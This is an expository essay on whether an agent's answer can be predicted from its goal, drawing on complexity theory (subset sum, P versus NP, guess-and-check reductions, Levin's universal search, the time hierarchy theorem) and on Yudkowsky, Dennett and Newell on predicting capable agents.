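# Can an agent's answer be predicted from its goal? The gap between checking a solution and finding one

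## Finding an answer, checking an answer, and predicting an agent from its goal

People often predict what an agent will do from what the agent wants. Someone who knows that a driver wants to reach the airport can guess which road the driver will take without knowing anything else about the driver's thoughts. This kind of prediction is harder when the agent wants the answer to a hard problem. An observer who knows that a codebreaker is looking for the key to a cipher knows that the key must turn the intercepted message into readable text. The observer can quickly check a key once the codebreaker announces it, but predicting the key beforehand may take the observer as much work as finding it takes the codebreaker.

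Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory a task requires, precisely describes the difference between checking an answer and finding one. People who accept the same theorems disagree about how much that difference limits our ability to predict agents.

### Search problems and checkers

A search problem consists of an input and a condition, and the task is to output any answer that meets the condition for that input. Any such answer is acceptable. A checker is a procedure that takes an input and a proposed answer and determines whether the answer is acceptable.

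In what complexity theorists call the subset sum problem, the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target, using each number at most once. Suppose the list is 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target is 9. Each of the six numbers is either in or out, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible selections, counting the empty one. Exactly two are correct: 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2. Checking an answer means confirming that the chosen numbers are on the list and add up to 9, which takes only a few additions.

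If the list has 100 numbers, there are 2^100 possible selections, or about 1.3 × 10^30, but checking one still takes fewer than 100 additions. A computer that tested a billion selections a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Many other tasks are also much harder to solve than to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a short essay on the subject, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Confirming a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

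"Search" here means any computation that arrives at an acceptable answer, whether or not it tries every possibility. In 1974 Horowitz and Sahni published a method for subset sum that is much faster than trying every selection, and the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) still uses it as its starting point. The method splits the list in half. The first half (3, 34, 4) can make the sums 0, 3, 4, 7, 34, 37, 38 and 41, and the second half (12, 5, 2) can make 0, 2, 5, 7, 12, 14, 17 and 19. For each sum from the first half, the method then looks in the second half's sums for the amount needed to reach 9. The sum 4 needs a 5, and the sum 7, from 3 + 4, needs a 2. Both are there, and no other pair works. The method computes sixteen sums instead of checking 64 selections. On 100 numbers each half has 2^50 sums, and the work falls from 2^100 steps to roughly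 2^50, or about 10^15, which takes around two weeks at a billion steps a second.

How much search a problem needs also depends on the input. *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (Jin and Mao, 2026) gives a method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the largest number on the list. If all 100 numbers are below a million, an ordinary computer can find a selection quickly. The example is hard only if the numbers are long, say thirty digits each, because the largest number is then about as big as the number of possible selections, and the method saves no time over trying them all.

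The hardest inputs can also differ greatly from typical ones, and a worst-case figure is a guarantee or limit for the hardest inputs of each size. For half a century, the best worst-case bound for subset sum was about 2^(n/2) steps, where n is the count of numbers. Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, lowered the exponent from n/2 by n/450,000, and they report that OpenAI had independently reached 2^(0.49n) earlier the same month. For 100 numbers, taking the formulas at face value, OpenAI's bound halves the work and Li and Ye's saves well under a tenth of one per cent. For random lists, Li and Ye cite a 2010 method by Howgrave-Graham and Joux that takes about 2^(0.337n) steps on average. For 100 numbers that is about 14 billion steps, which would take seconds or minutes at the speed assumed above. These are rough magnitudes because the formulas leave out constant factors and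 other overheads, but a predictor who faces ordinary lists may have a far easier time than one who must be ready for any list.

### What P versus NP asks

Complexity theorists measure a method by how its running time grows with the length of the input. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) defines a method as running in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that the method never takes more than n^k + k steps on an input of length n. If a method takes n² steps, doubling the input length quadruples the work, but if it takes 2^n steps, adding a single number to the list doubles the work.

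P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose acceptable answers are short and whose checkers run in polynomial time. An answer is short if its length also stays within a fixed power of the input's length. Subset sum is in NP because a selection is never longer than the list and can be added up quickly.

Cook states both classes in terms of yes-or-no questions, such as whether any selection from the list adds up to 9. This restriction matters little, because for a problem like subset sum, a fast method for answering the yes-or-no question gives a fast method for finding the selection. Cook shows this for logical formulas, and the same technique works on the list. We go through the numbers in order and ask whether the later numbers could complete the sum if this one were included. Including 3 leaves 6, which the later numbers can make,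 so 3 stays. The number 34 is too big. Including 4 leaves 2, which the later numbers can make, so 4 stays. Then 12 and 5 are too big, and 2 completes the sum. This finds 3 + 4 + 2 with six yes-or-no questions, one for each number, so a list of 100 numbers would take 100 questions.

The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same, meaning that every problem with a fast checker also has a fast method of solution. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, puts it as whether finding solutions is harder than checking them. The question was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in a post on the blog Computational Complexity (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP (Basu and Sabin, *AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026).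 Part of the case for that belief, as Cook notes, is that a vast number of programmers and engineers have looked for fast methods, with good commercial reasons to find them, and failed. However, beliefs about hardness are not always right. The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger and widely used assumption, turned out to be false in October 2026 (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

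A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. In *P Versus NP*, Karp describes how a technique from 1972 made it possible to prove thousands of problems from mathematics, engineering and everyday life NP-complete. Cook's list of such problems includes subset sum and the problem of deciding whether a network contains a group of half its points that are all linked to one another. The second is closely related to Fortnow's example of a Facebook employee who has to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. A polynomial-time method that solved subset sum for every list of numbers and every target could therefore also be used to find the 300 friends and to factor the product of the two primes.

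Whether a method is polynomial does not directly determine how long it takes to run. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial, but Cook remarks that no one could ever run it, even on an input of length 10. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, and that even if P differs from NP, existing programs might do well on the problems people care about. An argument from P versus NP to the limits of prediction has to address both possibilities.

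### Goals that a checker can express

The argument about prediction needs an agent, the solver, that looks for an acceptable answer and finds one. For this argument, knowing the solver's goal means having a checker, a procedure that can tell whether an answer is what the solver wants. A checker is easy to write for sums and ciphers, but not for much else. Cook considers what a fast method for all of NP would do for people who design airplane wings or compose music, and concludes that the benefit would depend on how well anyone could write an efficient procedure for recognising a good wing or a good piece. Someone who knows only that a composer wants to write a beautiful song does not yet have such a procedure.

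Goals also differ in whether the solver wants to satisfy a condition (find numbers that add up to 9) or find the best answer by some measure (find the fewest numbers that add up to 9). Both 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 meet the satisfying goal, but of the two only 4 + 5 meets the optimising goal.

The optimising goal leaves a predictor fewer answers to choose among, here just one. But it can make checking harder, since a checker must confirm both that the sum is right and that no shorter selection works. On the short list this means noticing that no single number equals 9. On the list of 100, if someone proposes a selection of 40 numbers, there are more than 10^28 shorter selections to rule out, and nobody knows a fast way to do it for every list. Optimal answers are not always this hard to check. For linear programming, which means maximising a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line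 relations, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that the solution can come with a certificate that proves it optimal, so a phone could verify what a large computer found.

### Three predictors

A predictor is anyone or anything that tries to state the solver's answer, or give a probability for each possible answer, before seeing it. What it can predict depends heavily on the information it has.

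A goal-only predictor knows the input and the solver's goal but not the solver's method. It knows the list and that the solver will return numbers that add up to the target, 9.

A method-knowing predictor also knows how the solver works, so it can repeat the solver's steps. Suppose the solver uses the procedure described above, going through the list in order and keeping a number whenever the later ones can complete the sum. Repeating those steps gives 3 + 4 + 2. Suppose another solver goes through the same list but leaves out each number whenever the later ones can complete the sum without it. This solver drops 3 and 34, has to take 4, drops 12, takes 5, and ends with 4 + 5. Both solvers have the same goal and both succeed. The method-knowing predictor predicts both answers correctly, but it has to redo each solver's computation unless it can find a shortcut.

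A trained predictor is trained on many earlier lists and the solver's answers to them. It may have learned the solver's tendency to keep early numbers without being given a description of it. Training may also have used a great deal of computation long before the new list arrived, which makes the predictor's total computation harder to count than that of the other two. Whether past answers help with a new and difficult list depends on what the lists have in common.

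The goal-only predictor matters most to the argument because it isolates what the goal contributes. On the short list, the goal narrows 64 possible selections to two, but someone still has to find those two, by the sixteen sums or some other way. With six numbers, this search is so short that it is easy to overlook. With 100 long numbers, the goal-only predictor is just as certain that the solver's selection will have the right sum, and just as able to confirm the selection when it sees it, but it must do its own search to name one. It can always try, and Goldreich presents a search method that is optimal for any given problem in NP, though he admits he has no clue how long it takes. If the search finds two acceptable answers, the goal gives no reason to expect one over the other.

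A predictor who knows only an agent's goal is often said to need a comparable search to find the agent's answer, meaning about the same amount of computation. This claim needs to specify whether the comparison is with the solver's own effort or with the best method for the problem, because the two can differ greatly. For example, a person who chose two 1000-digit primes and multiplied them can recite the factors without effort. A predictor who sees only the product, and knows only that this person will name the factors, faces the full difficulty of factoring.

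This question has practical importance for artificial intelligence because developers train language models to predict text, and much of that text records the answers of capable problem-solvers, such as proofs, chess moves, working programs and textbook solutions. If predicting these answers accurately requires search, then training for accurate prediction might produce a system that searches, even though its developers asked only for a predictor. Such a system could have much of the ability of the solvers it predicts, and it would matter a good deal what its internal search was for. If a predictor can instead do well from patterns in past answers, or from rough probabilities that never single out the exact answer, then there is much less reason to expect that training for accurate prediction will produce a system that searches.

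## The view that predicting a solver's answer means solving its problem

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, argued that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. Many observers had concluded that language models such as GPT-4 could never become more capable than human writers, because the models learn by predicting what those writers wrote. Yudkowsky replied that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. To predict what follows the product, a model has to factor it. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage this for large primes.

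The writer of such a list probably started with the primes and multiplied them, like the person described earlier, and so did no factoring. If the list gave the primes first, predicting the product would take one multiplication. The example shows that predicting text can take far more computation than writing it. Whether it takes more intelligence is less clear, since a machine can factor by repeating simple steps. The example also doesn't show what happens when the agent, like the predictor, starts without the answer and has to look for it.

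Such agents exist. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. A team factored the 250-digit number on the list in 2020, after several months on thousands of computers (Hall, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). The security engineer Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026, and gives its two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor for 30 years), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

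Suppose an observer had known in early September that Weis was going to publish the factors of that number. The observer would have known the input and the goal, and that Weis would succeed. But there are more than 10^132 primes with 135 digits, and knowing all this would not have identified the right ones. It seems the observer would have had to factor the number too in order to predict Weis's answer.

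### Turning a predictor into a solver

Suppose a predictor takes at most t steps and, on every input of a given size, names the solver's answer with probability at least p. Suppose also that it uses fresh randomness on each run, so that one wrong guess doesn't make the next more likely. The solver's answer is always acceptable, so whenever the predictor names it, the predictor's guess is acceptable too. Anyone who has the predictor and a checker can therefore solve the problem by running the predictor, checking its guess, and repeating until a guess passes.

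Each round costs t steps for the guess and v steps for the check. The first round always happens, the second happens with probability at most 1 − p, the third with probability at most (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore at most

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p,

and the expected time for the whole procedure is at most (t + v)/p.

Now suppose that every method for the problem needs an expected time of at least T on some input of this size. Guessing and checking is itself a method, so (t + v)/p must be at least T. Rearranging gives

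t ≥ pT − v.

If T is 10^12 steps, a check takes 10^3 steps, and the predictor is right 1% of the time, then t must be at least 10^10 − 10^3, or just under ten billion steps. Accepting this low success rate therefore cuts the work by a factor of about a hundred at most.

The same inequality limits how often a predictor with a fixed number of steps can be right. With the same T and v, a predictor that stops after a million steps can name the answer at most about one time in a million. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is GPT-4, which has a small, fixed number of steps to predict each word of text that people often spend hours or days writing. If part of the text came from a long search, and there was no faster way to find it, a predictor with so few steps will usually get it wrong.

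The bound is also close to the best possible. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) considers a problem whose answer is an n-bit string that can be found only by brute force. A machine can guess the first k bits at random and search through the rest. This takes about 2^(n−k) steps instead of 2^n, but it succeeds only if the guess was right, which has probability 2^(−k). The time divided by the probability of success is 2^n whatever k is. So a predictor can have a 1% chance of being right with about 1% of the work, and the inequality shows that it cannot do much better.

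Achille and Soatto also point out that repeated guessing has an infinite expected running time if the predictor usually answers quickly but occasionally runs forever, because one of the runs may never end. Stopping each run after t steps and starting again avoids this. If nobody knows what t should be, some schedules that try shorter and longer cutoffs in turn take only a logarithmic factor longer than the best fixed cutoff.

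Guessing and checking is useful in practice as well as in proofs. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how the cryptographer Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unreleased Anthropic paper. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from a text but designed to be hard to reverse. Michael DeBono recovered the title by using two language models to guess plausible titles. Each guess had only a small chance of being right, but checking it took almost no time. If the title had been a random string of the same length, the models could have done no better than guessing at random.

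The bound disappears if checking takes too long. In the example above, a check that takes 10^10 steps makes pT − v zero. The bound also applies only to a predictor that can handle any input of the given size, because for a single fixed input there is always a fast program that stores the answer. Anyone can now predict the factors a solver will give for Weis's number, because Weis has published them.

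For most problems the value of T is also a matter of belief. Nobody has proved that factoring a 270-digit number takes 30 GPU-years, and there may be a much faster method. But the argument does show that a good predictor would itself be a faster way to factor. Suppose a predictor had a 1% chance of naming a prime factor of any number of this kind each time it ran for one GPU-week. Running it repeatedly would factor such a number in about 100 GPU-weeks on average, or roughly two GPU-years, which is about a fifteenth of the computing time Weis used. Such a predictor might exist, but building it would be a discovery about factoring, whether or not the builder was interested in Weis.

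### Predictors that are right on only some inputs

The argument so far relied on fresh randomness. A deterministic predictor always gives the same guess for the same input, so rerunning it after a wrong guess is useless. If such a predictor is right on 1% of inputs, guessing and checking solves those inputs in t + v steps each and fails on the other 99%.

A similar bound holds under a stronger assumption. Suppose the best method takes T steps on every input, and no method takes fewer than T steps on average. One can run the predictor once, check its guess, and use the best method if the guess is wrong. If the predictor is right on a fraction p of inputs, this takes t + v + (1 − p)T steps on average. That cannot be less than T, so t must again be at least pT − v.

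The weak point is the assumption that every input is equally hard. Suppose one list in a hundred is easy because it contains only small numbers. A predictor could be right on exactly those lists and wrong on all the others, giving it a 1% success rate with almost no computation. In general, predicting and checking together must take at least as much computation as they save, and on easy inputs there is little to save. A strong bound on deterministic predictors therefore requires knowing that the problem is hard on most inputs. P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case, so it would not establish this or how often real inputs are hard.

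For a few problems, one can put the randomness back. RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, turns a message into a number, raises it to a fixed power, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number N. Suppose the solver is a codebreaker who decrypts such messages, and a deterministic predictor is right about 1% of them. When the predictor fails on an encrypted message, one can choose a random number r, encrypt it, and multiply the two encrypted numbers. The result is the encryption of the original message times r, and it is equally likely to be almost any encrypted message. The predictor therefore has about a 1% chance of being right about it, whatever the original message was. If the predictor is right, dividing its guess by r gives the original message. If the result fails the check, one can try again with a new r. So a predictor that is right about only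 a small fraction of RSA messages can be used to decrypt any of them. As far as anyone knows, no similar method works for every subset sum list.

### Knowing that the solver will succeed

A goal-only predictor has one advantage over someone who comes to the problem fresh. It knows that a solution exists, because the solver will find one. Someone given only a list of 100 long numbers and a target might spend weeks on it and still not know whether any selection adds up to the target. But knowing that a solution exists cannot make the predictor's job easy for the hardest inputs of an NP-complete problem such as subset sum, unless P equals NP.

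To see why, suppose some method found a selection in polynomial time whenever one existed, taking at most n^k + k steps on an input of length n. When no selection existed, the method could do anything, including print nonsense or run forever.

Suppose the list from before, 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2, now has a target of 30. We run the method for n^k + k steps, stop it if it is still going, and check whatever it has produced. If it has produced numbers from the list that add up to 30, a selection exists. If it has not, no selection exists, because the method would have found one in that time. On this list the check has to fail, since 34 is too big and the other five numbers add up to only 26.

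The same procedure would work for every list and target, so a fast method that worked only on solvable inputs would also give a fast way to decide which inputs are solvable. Because subset sum is NP-complete, P would then equal NP.

A predictor that succeeds only some of the time leads to nearly the same conclusion. If it names an acceptable selection with probability 1% on every solvable input, then 500 independent attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time. A fast predictor would therefore give a fast randomised test for every problem in NP, one that never reports a nonexistent answer and rarely misses a real one. Complexity theorists find this about as hard to believe as P equalling NP, though it would not quite prove that P equals NP.

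None of this applies to Yudkowsky's list. Every product of two primes has prime factors, so a promise that the factors exist adds nothing. As far as anyone knows, a fast factoring method would not make P equal NP, and a proof that P differs from NP would not show that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard mainly because many have tried and failed to find a fast method. That belief came into some doubt in November 2026, when rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring method. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November. Five days later Aaronson wrote that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only many rumours that he could not entirely dismiss. If such a method is found, predicting the next line of Yudkowsky's list may become easy.

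### The most that a goal-only predictor can need

The bound gives a minimum for the predictor's work, and a search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 gives a maximum. The method appeared in the same paper as his work on what are now called NP-complete problems. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the method too abstract but agreed to let Levin include it.

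The method, called universal search, needs only the input and a checker. It runs every possible program at once, checks each output, and stops at the first acceptable answer. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple variant in which the programs take turns in the order 1213121412131215 and so on. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every fourth and program 3 on every eighth.

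One of the programs in the queue is the solver's own, and the predictor does not need to know which. If the solver's program is l bits long and takes S steps on this input, and a check takes v steps, then universal search finds an acceptable answer after at most about 2^l × (S + v) steps. The check has to be fast because, as Hutter notes, an arbitrary program could output anything, and the search has to verify all of it.

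The factor 2^l does not depend on the input, so it is a constant. If we ignore constant factors, as complexity theorists often do, the minimum and the maximum are the same. A goal-only predictor then needs about as much time as the best method for the problem, and universal search achieves this even if nobody knows that method.

The constant is enormous, though. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, it is 2^100, which is more than 10^30. If the solver takes one second, universal search could take 4 × 10^22 years. This is no better than brute force for the list of 100 numbers, which has 2^100 selections. Universal search would overtake brute force only on longer lists, because the number of selections doubles with every added number while the constant does not grow. Real solvers are also much longer than 100 bits, and for a program of one kilobyte the constant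 has about 2,400 digits.

Hutter's algorithm avoids the large multiplier by searching through mathematical proofs as well as programs, and giving substantial running time only to programs it has proved to be correct and reasonably fast. On large inputs it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that meets its conditions. But it also needs a fixed number of steps at the start, which doubles with each bit in the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits would add more than 10^300 steps. Not knowing the solver's method therefore adds steps at the start instead of multiplying the running time, but either way the computation is too long to run.

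Levin does not think the constant has to be so large. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He takes this as a sign that people have some fairly efficient and universal way of guessing. In universal search, he says, each bit the programming language wastes doubles the time, so the language would have to waste almost none. He poses as an open problem whether some method for an NP-complete problem is so good that no other method beats it by a factor of ten, even on a selected infinite set of inputs. He has only a hunch about how the brain manages.

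A predictor that knows the solver's method avoids the factor, since it can run the solver's program in S steps. If the program is 100 bits long, knowing it makes prediction faster than universal search by a factor of 10^30. If the predictor knew only 60 of the bits, it would have to search over the other 40, and the factor would fall to about 10^12.

In practice, a predictor who knows only the goal would rarely have to start without a known method, because good methods are often public. Eisele writes that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. An observer who knew nothing about Weis's plans could also have downloaded factoring software, and would then have needed an amount of computation closer to 30 GPU-years than to 30 GPU-years times 10^30. For well-studied problems, predicting the answer from the goal alone may therefore take about as much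 computation as the solver used. It could take much more if the solver has found a new method and kept it secret.

If a problem has several acceptable answers, universal search may find a different one from the solver's. A product of two primes has only one factorization, apart from the order of the factors, so factoring it and predicting the solver's answer are the same task.

### Predicting a program without running it

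A predictor that has the solver's program can sometimes find its answer by a more efficient method than running the program step by step. Suppose the solver tries all 2^100 selections from a list of 100 numbers, and only one selection adds up to the target. The predictor can find the same selection in about 2^50 steps with Horowitz and Sahni's method of splitting the list in half.

No such shortcut works for every program. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 and which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. More exactly, if g(n) is a reasonable time limit that grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), then some yes-or-no problems can be solved within about g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n² steps. Levin mentions the same fact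 in passing when he writes that some slow polynomial-time algorithms have no faster replacement. The theorem does not depend on the answer to P versus NP or on any unproved assumption.

The proof constructs a program that prints the opposite of a predictor's answer. Suppose a predictor could take any program that stops within a trillion steps, together with the program's input, and correctly determine within ten billion steps whether the program will print "yes" or "no". Someone could then write a program, D, that takes a program's text as input, uses the predictor to find out what that program would print when given its own text, and prints the opposite.

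D takes ten billion steps to make the prediction and a few more to do the rest, so it stops well within a trillion steps, and the predictor should be right about it. But when D is given its own text as input, it prints "no" if the prediction is "yes" and "yes" if the prediction is "no". The predictor is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

This result is certain, but it implies less about solvers than it may seem to. D is built only to contradict the predictor, and nothing in the theorem implies that a program for subset sum or factoring is similarly hard to predict. D also contains the predictor's full text, so it is longer than the predictor, and a predictor with a large enough table of stored results could still be right about every short program. The theorem also rules out only predictors that are always right, and even a coin toss gets about half of all yes-or-no answers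 right. The theorem does establish that knowing an agent's method doesn't guarantee that its answer can be predicted with little computation. To show how much computation it takes to predict an agent from its goal, the argument still has to rely on the reduction and on whatever value of T one accepts.

### A real solver is itself a bounded computation

The main objection to this line of argument is that the solver finishes. It finds its answer in some number of steps, S, and anyone with its program, its input and any random numbers it used could repeat those steps and get the same result. If a person solves a particular list in an hour, an hour of the right kind of work is enough for that list, however hard the hardest lists may be. P versus NP therefore cannot make a real solver unpredictable in principle.

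The objection is correct, and the bound is consistent with it. T is the time the best method needs, and the solver's own method is one of the candidates. If the solver can handle every input of a given size in S steps, starting from the input alone, then T is at most S, and the bound never requires a predictor to do more work than the solver did. Predicting which road a driver will take to the airport is easy because the best route is easy to find. T is therefore small, and knowing the goal is nearly as good as knowing the answer.

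The reduction shows that, on the hardest inputs, predicting a solver's answer from its goal cannot take much less work than finding that answer by the best possible method, as long as checking an answer takes little work. The predictor therefore has to do about as much work as a solver that uses something close to the best method, though a clever predictor may be able to find the answer with less work than a wasteful solver.

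T is also defined by the best method that exists, which may not be one the predictor knows. A goal-only predictor that doesn't know a good method may have to do much more work than T, and universal search guards against this only very poorly. So the objection is right that an hour's work would be enough, but the predictor may not know what work to do.

The comparison with the solver changes if the solver has information that is not part of the input. The writer of Yudkowsky's list is the extreme case, since the writer had the answers before the problems existed. Smaller advantages matter too. Suppose a codebreaker needs a 60-bit key and has a note from an informant giving 20 of the bits. If trying keys is the only way to find the right one, the codebreaker has to try at most 2^40 keys, or about a trillion. A predictor without the note has to try up to 2^60, about a million times as many.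 Without the note, T is much larger than S, and even a predictor who knows exactly how the codebreaker works cannot repeat the search in the same time.

Tools and past work can give a solver the same kind of head start. In Achille and Soatto's account, which is based on universal search, a solver that has met many related problems can reuse parts of earlier solutions to describe a good method for a new problem in fewer bits. Each bit saved halves the search. If a newcomer needs 100 bits to specify a method and an experienced solver needs only 20, the newcomer's search is 2^80 (about 10^24) times as long. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the past data share with the solution, so experience on unrelated problems would bring no speed-up.

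Whether predicting a solver takes a search comparable to the solver's therefore depends on what information each starts with. The bound compares the predictor with the best method available to anyone who has the predictor's information. The predictor may need vastly more computation than the solver if the solver has private notes, or much less if the predictor has better notes.

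## The view that a goal predicts the result even when it cannot predict the answer

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a passenger whose local friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Someone who knew the city could easily predict the route, but the passenger can't tell at any junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. He is still confident enough of arriving to get into the car with a flight to catch. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make completely different turns.

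People who hold this view can accept the reduction, which turns a good predictor of exact answers into a solver, because they think goals were never good for predicting exact answers. If we know what an agent wants and that it is capable, we can predict the result, and often that is all we need.

### Confident of the win, unsure of the moves

Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. His best guess at either player's next move is whatever looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so he would predict the same move for both. His predictions for the two players differ only on the outcome of a game between them, which he expects to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. A vast number of positions do, so the prediction is vague, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would prove it wrong.

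Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes how we become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the agent becomes more capable. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a mind greater than ours and received a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have known all its moves in advance, but they did know that it would try to win.

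Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On each turn, a human opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The opponent's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When a move seemed unlikely to the opponent, Deep Blue has probably found something the opponent missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

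A perfect reasoner could not assign two programs the same move probabilities but different chances of winning. Multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of each possible game, and adding the probabilities of the games a program wins gives its chance of winning. People can expect different results only because nobody can do this calculation for all possible games.

Suppose a solver must choose numbers from a list of 100 long numbers so that they add up to a target, and only one selection works. A predictor with nothing better to go on might give each number a 50% chance of being selected, while being certain that the selection will have the right sum. Flipping a coin for each number would match all of the predictor's separate forecasts, but it would hit the target only about once in 10^30 tries. The separate forecasts therefore leave out most of what the predictor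 knows about the selection as a whole.

Arbital adds that this kind of uncertainty may disappear in a very simple domain. In noughts and crosses, for example, we know the best play, so no opponent can play better than a careful person.

### What follows from passing the check

A goal-only predictor can predict that if the solver succeeds, its answer will pass the checker, along with whatever follows from that with little computation. For example, suppose the solver must select numbers from the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 that add up to 9. The numbers 34 and 12 are too big, so neither will appear. Since 9 is odd, and 3 and 5 are the only odd numbers on the list, exactly one of those two will appear. The number 4 must also appear, because without it the largest possible sum is 5 + 2 = 7. The predictor can work this out without trying the selections one by one, and it holds whether the solver answers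 4 + 5 or 3 + 4 + 2.

Some effects of the answer are predictable in the same way. Suppose the numbers are the prices in euros of six items in a shop, and a customer wants to spend exactly 9 euros. The shop will take in 9 euros and have 51 euros' worth of stock left, and the 4-euro item will be gone. Whether the shop needs to reorder the 5-euro item depends on what the customer picks. Likewise, someone who knows that a codebreaker will find a key can predict that the codebreaker will soon be reading the enemy's messages, but not what the key is or what the messages contain.

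With 100 thirty-digit numbers, these easily computed facts don't narrow the possibilities much. The predictor can cross out every number larger than the target. It can add up the largest remaining numbers until they reach the target to find the fewest numbers the selection could contain. It also knows the last three digits of the sum, which typically rules out about 99.9% of the 2^100 selections but still leaves more than 10^27.

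The predictor can't easily work out the rest one detail at a time, either. If only one selection works, a fast method for reliably predicting whether any given number will appear would give the whole answer after 100 uses.

### Predicting what a rational agent would do

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. The player could trace the physical events inside the machine, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or follow its program, which he calls the design stance. He thought the best chess computers of the time were already too complex to predict in either way. That left the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational opponent that wants to win, working out the best move, and expecting the computer to make it.

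This is an attempt to predict the exact answer, and Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". They can fail if the position has no single best move, if the program has a weakness, or, in the case the reduction describes, if the player is worse than the computer at finding the best move.

The intentional stance works better when the best choice is obvious. In Dennett's example, a mouse sees that a cat is waiting by one hole and that there is cheese by the other, so anyone can predict which hole it will choose. The stance also works well for predicting results. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* quotes a later example of his in which a Martian and an Earthling predict the movements of a car. The Martian calculates physical paths over hundreds of metres to work out that the car will hit another vehicle unless it slows down at an intersection. The Earthling knows what the people in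 the car are trying to do, so can predict that the person who gets out to buy a bottle will get back in. The Earthling's success would look like magic to anyone who predicts only from physics.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a more formal version in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He describes an agent by its goals, possible actions and knowledge, and leaves out how it processes that knowledge. He predicts its behaviour from one principle: the agent will select any action that it knows will lead to one of its goals. If several actions would reach the goal, the agent selects them all, and the principle predicts only that it will perform one of them. A further goal, such as saving effort, might narrow the selection to one.

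Newell does not think that adding goals to a description of an agent always makes its behaviour predictable. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will marry. The story ends without revealing which door she chose, and Newell argues that we could not work it out even from a full description of her knowledge and goals. He calls this kind of description radically incomplete, because predicting whole ranges of behaviour also requires knowing how the agent processes information. He accepts this because we often have to predict agents whose inner workings we know little about.

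### Knowing the facts without knowing what follows from them

Newell unrealistically assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from the facts it knows. Dennett makes a similar assumption, that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs. He argues that without it, we can't rule out that the agent will do something utterly stupid, and then we can't predict anything.

Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that agents in the standard models of knowledge also have it, since they know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. If solvers had it, they would not need to search. Anyone who knew the list, the target and the rules of arithmetic would already know every selection that works, and the predictor would know them too.

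Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that people can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. It also uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by rewriting the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Far fewer could quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions.

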